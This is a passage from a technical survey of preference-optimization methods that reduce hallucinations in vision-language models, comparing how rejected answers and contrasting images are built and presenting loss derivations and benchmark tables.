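2. **Guided writing.** The program cuts each sentence of the chosen answer at a random point. The model completes the sentence using the masked image, the question and the chosen answer up to the cut. The program then joins the completed sentences. If a sentence starts with "yes" or "no", the program swaps the word half the time, because the model could otherwise infer the rest from it.
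3. **Similarity check.** A separate model converts the chosen and the rejected answer into vectors. If their cosine similarity is above 0.97, the program tries again with a new mask and new cuts. On the fifth attempt, the model writes the whole answer without guidance, and the program keeps it however similar it is.

Amirloo and colleagues suggest that they have to hide so many image tokens because LLaVA-1.6 encodes overlapping views of the same picture. Another likely reason is that the patches exchange information inside the vision encoder, so a single remaining token can reflect much more than its own patch.

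For the blue and red airplane, the model wrote "red and blue" with nothing hidden and "white" with 98 percent or more of the image tokens hidden. The second answer is fluent and believable but false. On 5,000 POVID examples, the first attempt produced a sufficiently different answer more than 74 percent of the time, and over 90 percent of the examples had one within four attempts.

Amirloo and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.6-7B with DPO on these 5,000 examples, changing only the rejected answers. The last column is the share of annotated objects that the model's descriptions mention:

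| Rejected answers | POPE | MMHal-V | LLaVA-Bench | Objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 68.1% |
| GPT-4V's | 88.18 | 2.93 | 81.89 | 71.8% |
| GPT-4V's and POVID's noise answers | 88.33 | 2.64 | 80.15 | 69.4% |
| BDHS | 88.75 | 2.71 | 86.33 | 75.6% |
| BDHS, written during training | 88.83 | 2.99 | 85.03 | 74.1% |
| BDHS with a noisy image and no masking | 88.60 | 2.48 | 84.53 | 75.2% |

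On this newer model, adding the noise answers from POVID's second stage to GPT-4V's answers lowered three of the four scores and barely changed POPE. Without GPT-4V's help, BDHS clearly improved the LLaVA-Bench score and object coverage. Its effect on hallucination is less certain, because the version with answers prepared in advance did no better on MMHal-V than the untrained model, and MMHal-V is too short for small differences to mean much.

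Rejected answers seem to work better when the model completes sentences than when it writes entire answers. With 98 percent of the image tokens hidden, the MMHal-V score after training was 2.68 with sentence completion and 2.25 with entire answers. With 99 percent hidden, the scores were 2.71 and 2.51, respectively.

Amirloo and colleagues recommend leaving a little of the image visible so that the errors are realistic. Compared with this, hiding every image token raised the MMHal-V score slightly, to 2.80, but lowered the LLaVA-Bench score from 86.33 to 84.15.

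### Hiding less, everything, or the right details

The bootstrapped method of Pi and colleagues has two sources of rejected answers. One of them, image-weakened prompting, adds noise to the image features after the encoder has processed the picture, which is later than POVID adds it. On MM-Vet, DPO with only these rejected answers scored just one point higher than imitating the chosen answers, which is weak evidence that the noisy features help.

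*Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization* removes the picture entirely and applies the idea to safety. The training data started as text-only Anthropic conversations in which people had marked the less harmful answer. A pipeline replaced a person, place or thing in each request with a picture and reworded the request, so that "tomatoes and eggs" might become "the food in the image". The result was 5,392 training examples and 275 test examples.

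The motivation was a small experiment on how much LLaVA relies on the wording of a request. The model refused to explain how to move "these items" across the Mexican border both when the picture showed drugs and when it showed a suitcase. Over ten such requests, replacing the picture with a harmless one halved the rate of appropriate answers.

In Blind Preference Optimization, the reference model answers each request without the picture. The loss adds two DPO terms, one comparing the chosen answer with the original rejected answer and one comparing it with the blind answer. Both terms use the intact picture. GPT-4V judged the share of safe answers from LLaVA-1.5 on the 275 test examples:

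| Training | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| None | 61.5% |
| DPO on the human-ranked pairs | 82.2% |
| DPO on the pairs with blind answers | 61.1% |
| Both | 89.1% |

The blind answers did not help on their own, which the study attributes to their lack of variety. But adding them to the human-ranked pairs made about 19 more of the 275 answers safe.

Results on another test, MM-SafetyBench, cast doubt on whether the model learned to use the picture better. The two methods differed most on harmful requests without a picture, which succeeded 75.6 percent of the time after ordinary DPO and 58.0 percent after Blind Preference Optimization. When the picture contained the harmful words as text, ordinary DPO did slightly better, with 60.7 percent of requests succeeding against 63.9 percent after Blind Preference Optimization. A safety rate also doesn't measure whether the model refuses harmless requests,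 so a model that refused everything would score perfectly.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining*, target the details that the chosen answer depends on. Their method, MBPO, changes the pixels in whatever direction makes the chosen answer less probable:

$$m^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(m^{(t)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_m\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid m^{(t)}, q)\big]\big)\Big)$$

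The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel, and $\eta$ is the step size, here 4/255 of the full brightness range. After each step, $\Pi$ keeps every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value, so a person would hardly notice the change. After 20 steps, the model answers the question from the altered image, and its answer becomes the rejected one.

One method also selects chosen answers that depend on the image. It scores each candidate by its Image Information Gain, which is the log probability of the answer given the real image minus its log probability given a blank one. It keeps the 10,000 highest-scoring answers out of 60,000.

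MBPO trains with a variant of GRPO in which the chosen answer earns a reward of 2 and the rejected one a reward of 0. Its results are therefore evidence about the pairs more than about DPO. The full method adds about 2,000 questions with checkable answers, but Liu and colleagues also tested the pairs alone. Each cell gives the share of Object HalBench answers with an absent object, then the share of MMHal-Bench answers with hallucinations:

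| Image used for the rejected answer | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.9% / 34% | 14.1% / 42% |
| Random noise | 10.2% / 36% | 12.4% / 38% |
| Adversarial noise | 7.8% / 33% | 7.5% / 38% |

Adversarial noise reduced object hallucinations much more than random noise did, but the two were about equal on MMHal-Bench. Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit to the altered image losing the relevant information, which leaves the model to answer from language habits. But an adversarial change can also make the encoder detect something that isn't there. When the model described a dog leaning out of a car window as a dog in a stroller, it may have guessed from habit, or its encoder may have detected a stroller in the altered pixels. The model wouldn't make the second kind of error with an ordinary photograph.

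*RE-ALIGN* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generates rejected answers by showing the model a different image, with nothing blurred or masked. GPT-4o mini writes questions and answers for 11,000 images from LLaVA-Instruct, then blanks out words for objects, attributes and relations in the chosen answer. CLIP finds the most similar other images in the collection. Given one of these, the model in training fills in the blanks, and the result becomes the rejected answer if its similarity to the chosen answer is below 0.95. Otherwise, the model tries the next image.

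The errors should be realistic because the missing words describe a similar real scene. Yet with ordinary DPO, these response pairs hardly changed LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Training | ScienceQA | TextVQA | POPE, random objects | POPE, likely objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.02 | 58.18 | 88.14 | 85.10 |
| DPO on Re-Align's response pairs | 66.26 | 58.24 | 88.18 | 85.23 |

Re-Align's full method also uses the retrieved images in image pairs, and most of its improvement on these tests appeared only after Xing and colleagues added those pairs. POPE may understate the effect of the response pairs, because it consists only of yes/no questions and the training concerns longer answers.

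### Too little noise and too much

The same amount of noise can be too weak for one question and too strong for another. Amirloo and colleagues show this with the version of BDHS that uses noisy images. With 300 steps of noise, the model still correctly identified Big Ben's tower and its location in London, but it answered a question about a street sign by saying that the picture was blurry.

At 500 steps, more than 99 percent of the answers eventually passed the similarity check, most of them because the model had answered that the image was too blurry or noisy to judge. Such an answer differs from the chosen one, but the pair trains the model not to call a clear picture blurry, which it had little reason to do anyway. Masking avoids this problem because it adds no visible noise for the model to describe.

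A stronger adversarial attack isn't always better either. Qwen2-VL-7B trained with 5 steps of MBPO's attack mentioned absent objects in 4.5 percent of its Object HalBench answers, compared with 7.8 percent with 20 steps. But it hallucinated in 40 percent of its MMHal-Bench answers with 5 steps, compared with 33 percent with 20.

### Rejected answers that are still true

Even without a proper view of the image, the model can give the correct answer by guessing or because it has memorized it. Even with every image token hidden and no guidance, 7 percent of the answers in the last BDHS attempt were too similar to the correct answer. Amirloo and colleagues note that LLaVA-1.6 had already trained on the same images and questions, so it may have memorized some of the answers.

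A similarity check catches answers that repeat the chosen one, but it doesn't test whether a different answer is false. With 98 percent of the image tokens hidden, the model described the photograph of Big Ben as a clock tower with a blue sky. This is less specific than the chosen answer, but it may be entirely true. In an example from Liu and colleagues, random noise obscured the image of the dog, and the model wrote that the dog was riding in a car and looking outside with its mouth open. The chosen answer describes the dog sticking its head out of the car window and licking its nose. If the first description became the rejected answer, training would make a mostly correct statement less likely.

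Re-Align has the same weakness. In its illustration, the chosen answer describes a man and a dog as "either jogging or walking" along the shore, while the refilled answer describes them as walking or standing. A single photograph might not be enough to tell which is right.

Requiring a larger difference between the chosen and rejected answers doesn't solve this. When Xing and colleagues lowered the similarity limit from 0.95 to 0.85 in the full method, POPE with random objects rose from 88.65 to 88.96, but TextVQA, a test of reading text in pictures, fell from 58.55 to 57.31. A lower limit removes near-copies, but also answers with one small, clearly false detail, which may be the most useful.

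### Cues that remain in the wording

Hiding the image from the writer doesn't ensure that the model needs the image to tell the answers apart. The formula that Li, Fan and colleagues derived for reward models shows why. Let $p$ be the distribution of the chosen answers. Suppose the rejected answers come from the model without the image, $\pi(y \mid q)$, and nobody edits either side to match the other. Up to a constant and a scaling factor, the score that best separates them is

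$$\log\frac{p(y \mid m,q)}{\pi(y \mid q)} = \log\frac{p(y \mid m,q)}{\pi(y \mid m,q)} + \log\frac{\pi(y \mid m,q)}{\pi(y \mid q)}$$

These methods aim for the last term, which rewards an answer for becoming more probable when the model sees the picture. It closely resembles Image Information Gain. The term before it compares the writer of the chosen answers with the model when both have the picture, so it includes differences in accuracy but also in length, vocabulary and style. This term may be large in POVID and BDHS, because GPT-4 wrote the chosen answers and LLaVA writes the rejected ones. Reusing most of the chosen answer reduces the difference but doesn't remove it.

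Some rejected answers contain much plainer cues, such as broken words or remarks about blur. In a side experiment on inserted errors, Amirloo and colleagues tested an obvious cue by adding statements that the rejected answers were factually incorrect. The trained model performed worse than with realistic errors alone.

They also trained LLaVA-1.6-7B on BDHS answers written with 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 steps of noise, and the results were nearly the same at every level. This is surprising because the noise at 100 steps is only about a ninth as strong as at 500 and leaves the picture almost clean. The share of objects mentioned was between 74.5 and 76.1 percent, compared with 68.1 percent before training, and MMHal-V was between 2.38 and 2.49. Much of the effect may therefore come from contrasting GPT-4's text with LLaVA's, regardless of how much of the image LLaVA could see. The similarity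 check makes this less certain, since it selects for answers that differ even when the picture is clear. Running the same procedure with an untouched image would separate the two explanations.

Letting the same model write the chosen answer with a clear view, as P²-DPO does, makes the style of the two answers more alike.

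## Pairs in which the image changes and the answer stays the same

An ordinary preference pair, or response pair, has one image and two answers, while an image pair has one answer and two images, only one of which fits the answer. Because the answer is worded identically on both sides, only the images distinguish the better side from the worse one.

### mDPO's image pairs

After finding that Bunny-v1.0-3B gained about as much from DPO without the images, Wang and colleagues added image pairs to the training. Their method, mDPO, keeps the chosen answer $y_w$ and compares its implicit reward for the original image $m_w$ with its implicit reward for an altered copy $m_l$:

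$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w,q)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_l,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m_l,q)}\right)$$

For the photograph of the parked motorcycle, the answer is that no one is riding it. If training raises the answer's log ratio to +2 with the photograph and lowers it to −1 with a crop that shows only the wall behind, the margin at $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.3 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.554. If training instead raises the log ratio to +2 with both images, the margin is 0 and the loss stays at 0.693.

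As with response pairs, the margin can grow while the chosen answer becomes less probable. Wang and colleagues therefore add an anchor term, which looks at the chosen answer and the original image alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w,q)} - \delta\right)$$

With $\delta = 0$, this term is 0.693 at the start of training. It rises to 1.313 if the log ratio falls to −10 and drops to 0.313 if it reaches +10. The full mDPO loss is the sum of the ordinary DPO loss, the image-pair loss and the anchor term.

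On MMHal-Bench, Bunny scored 2.28 after ordinary DPO, 2.36 with the anchor but no image pairs, and 2.96 with the full mDPO loss. About half of the gain from DPO to mDPO came from the benchmark's 12 false-premise questions, which ask about something that isn't in the picture. Bunny's average score on these rose from 1.50 to 4.17 out of 6, a total gain of 32 points, compared with about 65 points over all 96 questions. This makes sense because image pairs train the model to assign a lower probability to an answer when the evidence for it is missing. But 12 questions are too few for a precise estimate.

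The model's AMBER descriptions covered 75.6 percent of the annotated objects before preference training, 74.1 percent after DPO and 67.4 percent after mDPO. Some of the reduction in hallucinations may therefore come from mentioning fewer objects.

Wang and colleagues tried several kinds of second image, including crops of the original, augmented copies and random images, and their default crop gave the best results. They call it "crop 0-20%", which doesn't specify whether the percentage is the share of the picture they keep or the share they remove. If they keep a tenth of the motorcycle photograph, the second image might show only a wheel, which would give the answer little support. If they remove a tenth, the motorcycle is probably still there with no rider, so the answer is as true of the second image as of the first, and the loss would penalize the model for giving it.

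Replacing the original with a random image makes the label almost always right, but the model can distinguish the two by detecting only that the random image doesn't show a motorcycle. A mild change of color or brightness leaves most answers true.

### Why log Z doesn't cancel

The rewards of both answers in a response pair contain the same term $\beta\log Z(m,q)$, which therefore cancels. In an image pair, the two rewards contain different terms, $\beta\log Z(m_w,q)$ and $\beta\log Z(m_l,q)$. Write $u$ for the margin in mDPO's image-pair loss. The difference between the rewards is then $u + c$, where

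$$c = \beta\log Z(m_w,q) - \beta\log Z(m_l,q)$$

The Bradley-Terry model gives the loss $-\log\sigma(u+c)$, but mDPO uses $-\log\sigma(u)$. In their SymMPO paper, Liu and colleagues object that this omits $c$, which differs from pair to pair.

$\beta\log Z(m,q)$ is the highest value that any model can reach on the RLHF objective for that image and question, so $c$ measures how much better a model could do with the first image than with the second. If the second image is so damaged that no answer about it can be good, $c$ is positive. Part of the preference for the first image is then due to the image itself, so a smaller margin is enough to account for the preference.

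Liu and colleagues also work out what the omission does to training. Since $c$ doesn't depend on the parameters of the model, the gradient points in the same direction with or without it. Only the weight changes, from $\sigma(-u-c)$ to $\sigma(-u)$:

| Margin $u$ | Weight if $c = -1$ | Weight in mDPO | Weight if $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.269 | 0.119 | 0.047 |

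So mDPO updates the model too strongly on some pairs and too weakly on others, but always in the right direction, which makes the fault milder than it may sound. Liu and colleagues argue that this unevenness makes a model attend too much to images with little information and too little to complex ones. Their claim is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can compute $Z$.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, raise the same objection but describe $Z$ as dependent on the model in training. If that were so, the gradient would also be missing a term. However, the definition of $Z$ doesn't support this. Substituting DPO's formula for the reward into it gives

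$$Z(m,q) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m,q)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m,q)}\,Z(m,q) = Z(m,q)$$

which holds for every positive value of $Z$, because the model's probabilities add up to 1. The trained model therefore leaves $Z$ undetermined, and so do response pairs. mDPO fills the gap with an assumption, that $Z$ is the same for both images. The result is a usable training objective, but one that no longer follows from the derivation of DPO.

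Deng and colleagues tried to measure how much the mismatch in $Z$ hurts performance by training the open model LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-Qwen-7B on either response pairs or image pairs from the same data. Averaged over five benchmarks, the model trained on image pairs scored 1.97 points lower than the one trained on response pairs when a generator had drawn the second images, and 0.56 points lower when the second images were edited photographs. They attribute the gap to the mismatch. But image pairs, unlike response pairs, never show the model a wrong answer to the original image, so we can't be certain that the mismatch caused the gap.

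### Two images, two answers, labels swapped

SymMPO avoids the problem by going back to response pairs. Each example has two similar images, $m$ and $m'$, with an answer for each, $y$ and $y'$. For the first image $y$ is the chosen answer and $y'$ the rejected one, and for the second image the labels are swapped:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(m,q,y) - \hat r(m,q,y')\big) - \log\sigma\big(\hat r(m',q,y') - \hat r(m',q,y)\big)$$

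Each of the two comparisons has a single image, so $Z$ cancels in both.

The swap also removes the reward for text-only cues. Suppose the implicit reward ignores the image, so that $y$ leads $y'$ by the same amount $d$ whichever image the model receives. The loss is then

$$-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d) = \log\left(2 + e^{d} + e^{-d}\right)$$

Since $e^d + e^{-d}$ is never less than 2, the loss is never less than $\log 4 = 2\log 2$, or about 1.386. It reaches this minimum only at $d = 0$, when the model has learned no preference at all. Whatever an image-blind preference gains on one image, it loses at least as much on the other:

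| What training has taught the model | Margin, first image | Margin, second image | Summed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1.386 |
| A mild preference for the wording of $y$ | 1 | −1 | 1.627 |
| A strong preference for the wording of $y$ | 4 | −4 | 4.036 |
| A mild preference for the answer that fits each image | 1 | 1 | 0.627 |
| A strong preference for the answer that fits each image | 4 | 4 | 0.036 |

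A strong preference for one response's wording nearly eliminates the loss on an ordinary response pair but produces a high loss on a symmetric example. The bound doesn't depend on how strong the cue is or whether anyone has noticed it, which is a clear advantage over removing cues from a dataset one by one.

But the bound applies only to what training changes, so a model that favored one kind of wording before training could still favor it afterward.

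SymMPO's second term penalizes the squared difference between the two margins. Liu and colleagues reason that similar images should produce margins of similar size. The split into text and image parts suggests another reason this could help. If $t$ is the text part of the margin and $a$ and $b$ are the image parts for the two images, the margins are $t + a$ and $-t + b$, and their difference is $2t + a - b$. When the image parts are equal, only $2t$ remains, so the term directly penalizes a preference based on wording. Liu and colleagues give the term a weight of only 0.0001, but they compute it without the factor $\beta$, which makes the differences larger.

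A similar argument holds for image pairs if they come in both directions. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) use such pairs in Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization (S-VCO). According to Deng and colleagues, S-VCO trains the model to give $y$ a higher reward with $m$ than with $m'$, and $y'$ a higher reward with $m'$ than with $m$. Each loss is still missing its $\log Z$ term, but the missing amounts are $c$ and $-c$, so they cancel in the sum of the two margins, though not in each loss separately. While the margins and $c$ are small, the loss is close to linear, so the error nearly disappears.

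The labels in a symmetric example are correct only if each answer is false for the other image. SymMPO uses CLIP to find the most similar other image in the dataset, then generates an answer for it with the same pipeline used for the first image. In one example, the question is how the people in a picture know each other. The first picture shows two men and a woman at a wooden table, and the second shows two men, a woman and a child with two dark bottles. The child makes it clear which answer belongs to which picture. But one answer calls the people a family and the other calls them relatives or close friends, and neither relationship can be confirmed from the pictures. If two pictures are so alike that both answers fit both of them, the labels contradict each other and the best the model can do is favor neither answer.

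Liu and colleagues compared the methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with the same 21,400 images and questions and two epochs of training for each:

| Training | Object HalBench answers with an absent object | MMHal-Bench answers with hallucinations | AMBER yes/no accuracy | HallusionBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 56.2% | 71.8% | 41.7% |
| DPO | 12.9% | 49.0% | 71.3% | 40.2% |
| mDPO | 19.9% | 50.0% | 80.6% | 42.8% |
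| SymMPO | 19.5% | 42.7% | 82.6% | 44.3% |

HallusionBench has questions about illusions and about pictures that contradict what a model learned in training. On both yes/no measures in the table, ordinary DPO made the model slightly worse, while mDPO and SymMPO, which vary the image, improved it. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 showed a similar pattern on AMBER, where accuracy was 69.2 percent after DPO, 83.8 after mDPO and 84.9 after SymMPO.

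Ordinary DPO did clearly best on Object HalBench, which tests detailed descriptions. Liu and colleagues blame their captions, which miss fine detail and so introduce errors into the preference pairs. But DPO was trained on the same response pairs, so these errors could explain worse descriptions from every method trained on them, but not why SymMPO did worse than DPO. Counting how many real objects the descriptions mention would help explain the gap, because DPO may have scored best by naming fewer of them.

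SymMPO's advantage over mDPO also does not prove that $Z$ matters. SymMPO needs a correct answer for the second image in every pair, so it trains the model on more correct answers. When Liu and colleagues removed only the symmetric loss, AMBER accuracy fell by just 0.9 points, to 81.7 percent, and the MMHal-Bench rate rose to 50.0 percent. Removing the anchor terms instead lowered AMBER accuracy by 3.1 points, to 79.5 percent, and raised the MMHal-Bench rate to 59.4 percent.

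### Both images in one prompt

Deng and colleagues restore the cancellation in another way. Their method, In-Context Visual Contrastive Optimization (IC-VCO), puts both images into the same prompt and adds an instruction such as "respond based on the first image". Writing $M$ for the two images together and $\hat q$ for the question with this instruction, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(M,\hat q,y) - \hat r(M,\hat q,y')\big)$$

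Both answers now have the same input and therefore the same $Z(M,\hat q)$. A second comparison refers to the other image and swaps the labels, so an image-blind preference again can't get the summed loss below $2\log 2$. The images appear in random order so that the model can't link an answer to a position.

People usually ask a vision-language model about one image at a time, so IC-VCO also trains on ordinary response pairs with a single image. Another term carries over what the model learns from seeing both images to the single-image case. For each example, let $p_{\text{multi}}$ be the probability $\sigma(\text{margin})$ with two images in the prompt and $p_{\text{single}}$ the same probability with one. If $p_{\text{multi}}$ is 0.8 and $p_{\text{single}}$ is 0.6, the term pulls $p_{\text{single}}$ towards 0.8. It does nothing if $p_{\text{single}}$ is already higher than $p_{\text{multi}}$,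 or if the two-image comparison doesn't favor the right answer ($p_{\text{multi}} \le 0.5$).

Deng and colleagues retrained the earlier methods on the same examples and starting models. They used two sets of second images, one that a text-to-image model had generated and one made by editing the originals. The table gives the average over HallusionBench, AMBER's yes/no questions and three tests of perception and robustness:

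| Training | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, generated | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, edited | LLaVA-OneVision, generated | LLaVA-OneVision, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.14 | 59.14 | 62.46 | 62.46 |
| DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
| V-DPO | 60.15 | 60.38 | 65.08 | 66.31 |
| S-VCO | 60.81 | 61.41 | 66.00 | 66.34 |
| mDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
| SymMPO | 61.50 | 62.11 | 65.88 | 66.13 |
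| IC-VCO | 62.83 | 63.35 | 66.26 | 66.82 |

These results give the $\log Z$ objection little support. SymMPO avoids the mismatch that mDPO has, yet each scored higher than the other in two of the four columns, by at most 0.2 points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SymMPO, because Deng and colleagues left out its ordinary DPO term, which needs additional rejected answers. S-VCO also has the mismatch, but it was the best of the earlier methods on LLaVA-OneVision with both sets of images.

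IC-VCO has the highest average in every column. On LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, about two thirds of its lead over the next best method comes from one benchmark, BLINK, where it scored 48.9 with generated images and mDPO scored 44.9. Many BLINK questions require comparing several images, and IC-VCO is the only method in the table that trains on prompts with two images. Its lead may partly reflect that training rather than a better understanding of single images.

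The anchor had a larger effect than any other component. With edited images, removing the anchor terms lowered IC-VCO's average from 63.35 to 61.15, which is below mDPO and SymMPO. Removing the transfer from two images to one lowered it only to 63.04. Since ordinary DPO has no anchor, part of the gap between DPO and the methods at the bottom of the table may be unrelated to images. Deng and colleagues could have settled this by training DPO with an anchor.

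IC-VCO did less well on relations between objects. Training with it on edited images lowered LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave's accuracy on AMBER's relation questions from 74.5 percent to 70.5 percent, while S-VCO raised it to 79.2 percent. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because few of their edits concern relations (828 of the 19,453 examples). But S-VCO was trained on the same examples, so the shortage can't be the only cause.

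### Ways to make the second image

A useful second image makes the answer false while changing as little else as possible. The methods differ in how close they come to this, and in what else they change:

| Second image | Used in | Main risk to the label | What else could separate the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop of the original | mDPO | The answer may still be true | Missing borders, unusual framing |
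| Original with an object removed | AdaViP | The answer may not mention the object | Traces where the object was |
| Original with key elements replaced | V-DPO | The new element may also fit the answer | Traces of the replacement |
| New picture from a text description | S-VCO | The generator may not follow the description | Background, lighting and style |
| Similar real photograph | SymMPO | Both answers may fit both images | A different scene |
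| Original with one detail edited | IC-VCO | The edit may fail | Traces of the edit |

V-DPO (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) erases important parts of the photograph and has a generative model fill the gaps with something else. AdaViP deletes objects. If the answer says that a dog lies beside a chair, deleting the dog makes the answer false, and the fill is unlikely to make it true again. Deletion can teach a model to notice that an object is missing, but not to tell a brown dog from a black one.

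For spatial relations, Deng and colleagues mention that S-VCO's developers also explored mirroring the photograph, which turns a cup to the left of a plate into a cup to its right. This is easy and exact, but it only works for left and right. It also mirrors any writing in the picture, which could reveal that the second image was altered.

*HII-DPO* (2026) uses counterfactual images that induce hallucinations. If a model habitually adds forks to its descriptions of meals, such an image could show a laid table without a fork. The picture then directly conflicts with the model's language habits, whereas a random change to the photograph may affect something the model would never have got wrong.

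*Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents MISP-DPO, which sets several rejected images against one preferred image. A natural loss for one winner among $K+1$ images extends the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{\hat r(m_w,q,y)}}{e^{\hat r(m_w,q,y)} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\hat r(m_k,q,y)}}$$

This loss pushes down the answer's reward for image $k$ with a strength equal to that image's share of the denominator. Suppose the implicit reward is 1 for the right image and 0, −1 and −1 for three wrong ones. The wrong images' shares are 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08, so the loss pushes hardest on the wrong image with the highest reward. If that reward is high because the answer happens to be true of the image, the loss pushes hardest on a mislabelled image. The $\log Z$ problem also remains, with a different missing term for every image.

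ChartCF (2026) deals with charts, which can be edited with a precision that photographs don't allow. A program that has drawn a chart can redraw it with one bar taller and leave every pixel that doesn't depend on that bar unchanged. The new chart has no generator style to detect, and the altered value is known exactly.

### Spotting the editing and not the content

Image pairs remove text-only cues but can introduce cues of another kind. If every rejected image is a crop or comes from an image generator, a model could lower the loss by learning to recognize crops or generated pictures. To see when this works, suppose the implicit reward is a sum of three parts:

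$$\hat r(m,q,y) = a(y) + b(m) + s(m,y)$$

Here $a$ depends only on the answer, $b$ only on the image, and $s$ on whether the two match. In a one-way image pair such as mDPO's, $a$ cancels but $b$ stays, so a model can get a positive margin every time just by making confident, detailed answers more likely when the photograph is undamaged. It can't make every possible answer more likely, because the probabilities must add up to 1, but it can do this for the kind of answers that appear in the dataset. In SymMPO, $b$ cancels and $a$ enters the two comparisons with opposite signs. In S-VCO, $a$ cancels and $b$ enters with opposite signs. If a model has learned only $a$ and $b$, neither method's summed loss can fall below $2\log 2$.

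Symmetric training therefore doesn't reward the model for recognizing edited images. But the model can still take a subtler shortcut by matching the style of the image to the style of the answer. Suppose one writer's answers always accompany the original photographs, and another writer's answers always accompany the generated pictures. The model can then learn which image style goes with which writing style. This match counts as $s(m,y)$, so the loss decreases on both sides without the model checking any facts.

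SymMPO avoids most of this by using retrieved photographs. Both images are real and come from the same collection, and one pipeline writes both answers, so neither side has a distinctive style. Deng and colleagues still criticize retrieval because a retrieved picture differs from the original in its background, lighting and many objects at once. The answers differ in the same ways, so a model can easily match each answer to its image without using fine detail. They criticize generated pictures for the same reason, since a text description can't specify everything in a scene and the generator invents the rest.

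Their alternative is to edit one detail and leave the rest alone. The process starts from SymMPO's images, questions and answers:

1. QwenVL-Plus, a vision-language model, reads an example and plans an edit. If the rejected answer contains a specific error, the edit makes this error true. For a red kettle that the rejected answer calls blue, the kettle becomes blue. Otherwise, the edit contradicts something in the chosen answer.
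2. QwenVL-Plus changes only the affected words of the chosen answer, so that it fits the edited picture.
3. Qwen-Image-Edit, an image editor, carries out the plan.
4. QwenVL-Plus checks the result, corrects small mismatches in the text and discards failed edits.

The process succeeded for 91 percent of the examples. Edited images were much closer to the originals than generated ones, with an average CLIP similarity of 94.7 compared with 72.9. The two answers share nearly all their wording, so their styles also need little matching. QwenVL-Plus both plans and judges the edits, so it may accept an edit it has misread.

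During training, models identified the right answer less often in the edited pairs than in the generated ones. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that the edited pairs require closer attention to the picture. Failed edits that the check missed would also lower accuracy, because a model can't learn to predict a wrong label.

Benchmark results are more informative because the test images don't come from the editor, so skill at spotting edits wouldn't help. Every method improved when edited images replaced generated ones, by between 0.08 and 1.23 points. However, the answers in the edited set also differ from each other in fewer words, and Deng and colleagues used the record of the changed words to focus the single-image training on them for all the methods. For IC-VCO on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, this focus accounts for about 0.25 of the 0.52 points gained. On LLaVA-OneVision, ordinary DPO,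 which never compares the two images directly, improved by 1.11 points, more than mDPO, S-VCO, SymMPO or IC-VCO. Better-matched answers may therefore explain much of the benefit.

Liu and colleagues found something similar when they tested different second images. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, photographs resembling the original, noisy copies and generated pictures worked better than black images or crops of half the original width and height. A black image is the easiest to recognize without reading any content. SymMPO did better than mDPO with every kind of second image except the black one, for which no sensible second answer exists.

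None of these experiments directly tests whether a model has learned to detect the editing. One test would be to run the original photographs through the same editor with an instruction that changes nothing, so that both images carry the editor's traces. If a model's accuracy on held-out pairs then fell, it had been relying on those traces. Another test would be to compare the margins on edited pairs with those on pairs of real photographs of the same scene before and after a small change, such as a table with and without a cup.

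## What the choice of pairs does to the trained model

Papers often introduce a new dataset of preference pairs together with a new loss or a different model, which makes it hard to tell what changed the result. Comparisons that train one model on several datasets are more informative. In 2024, Amirloo and colleagues used DPO to train LLaVA-1.6-7B on each of three datasets: VLFeedback, where GPT-4V ranked the answers; POVID, where GPT-4V inserted errors; and RLHF-V, where people corrected the answers.

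### Three datasets, one model

The datasets differ greatly in size, so Amirloo and colleagues also trained the model on 5,000 random examples from each. MMHal-V is the version of MMHal-Bench whose judge sees the image, and the last column is the share of annotated objects that the model's descriptions mention:

| Training data | POPE | MMHal-V | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
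| None | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 43.94 | 68.1% |
| VLFeedback, 80,000 | 81.84 | 2.99 | 90.55 | 43.85 | 66.7% |
| POVID, 17,000 | 88.09 | 3.07 | 78.05 | 40.60 | 73.5% |
| RLHF-V, 5,700 | 83.86 | 3.26 | 70.58 | 37.16 | 64.3% |
| VLFeedback, 5,000 | 86.31 | 3.00 | 83.10 | 43.21 | 68.0% |
| POVID, 5,000 | 88.18 | 2.93 | 81.89 | 43.39 | 71.8% |
| RLHF-V, 5,000 | 84.39 | 3.35 | 72.09 | 39.72 | 64.7% |

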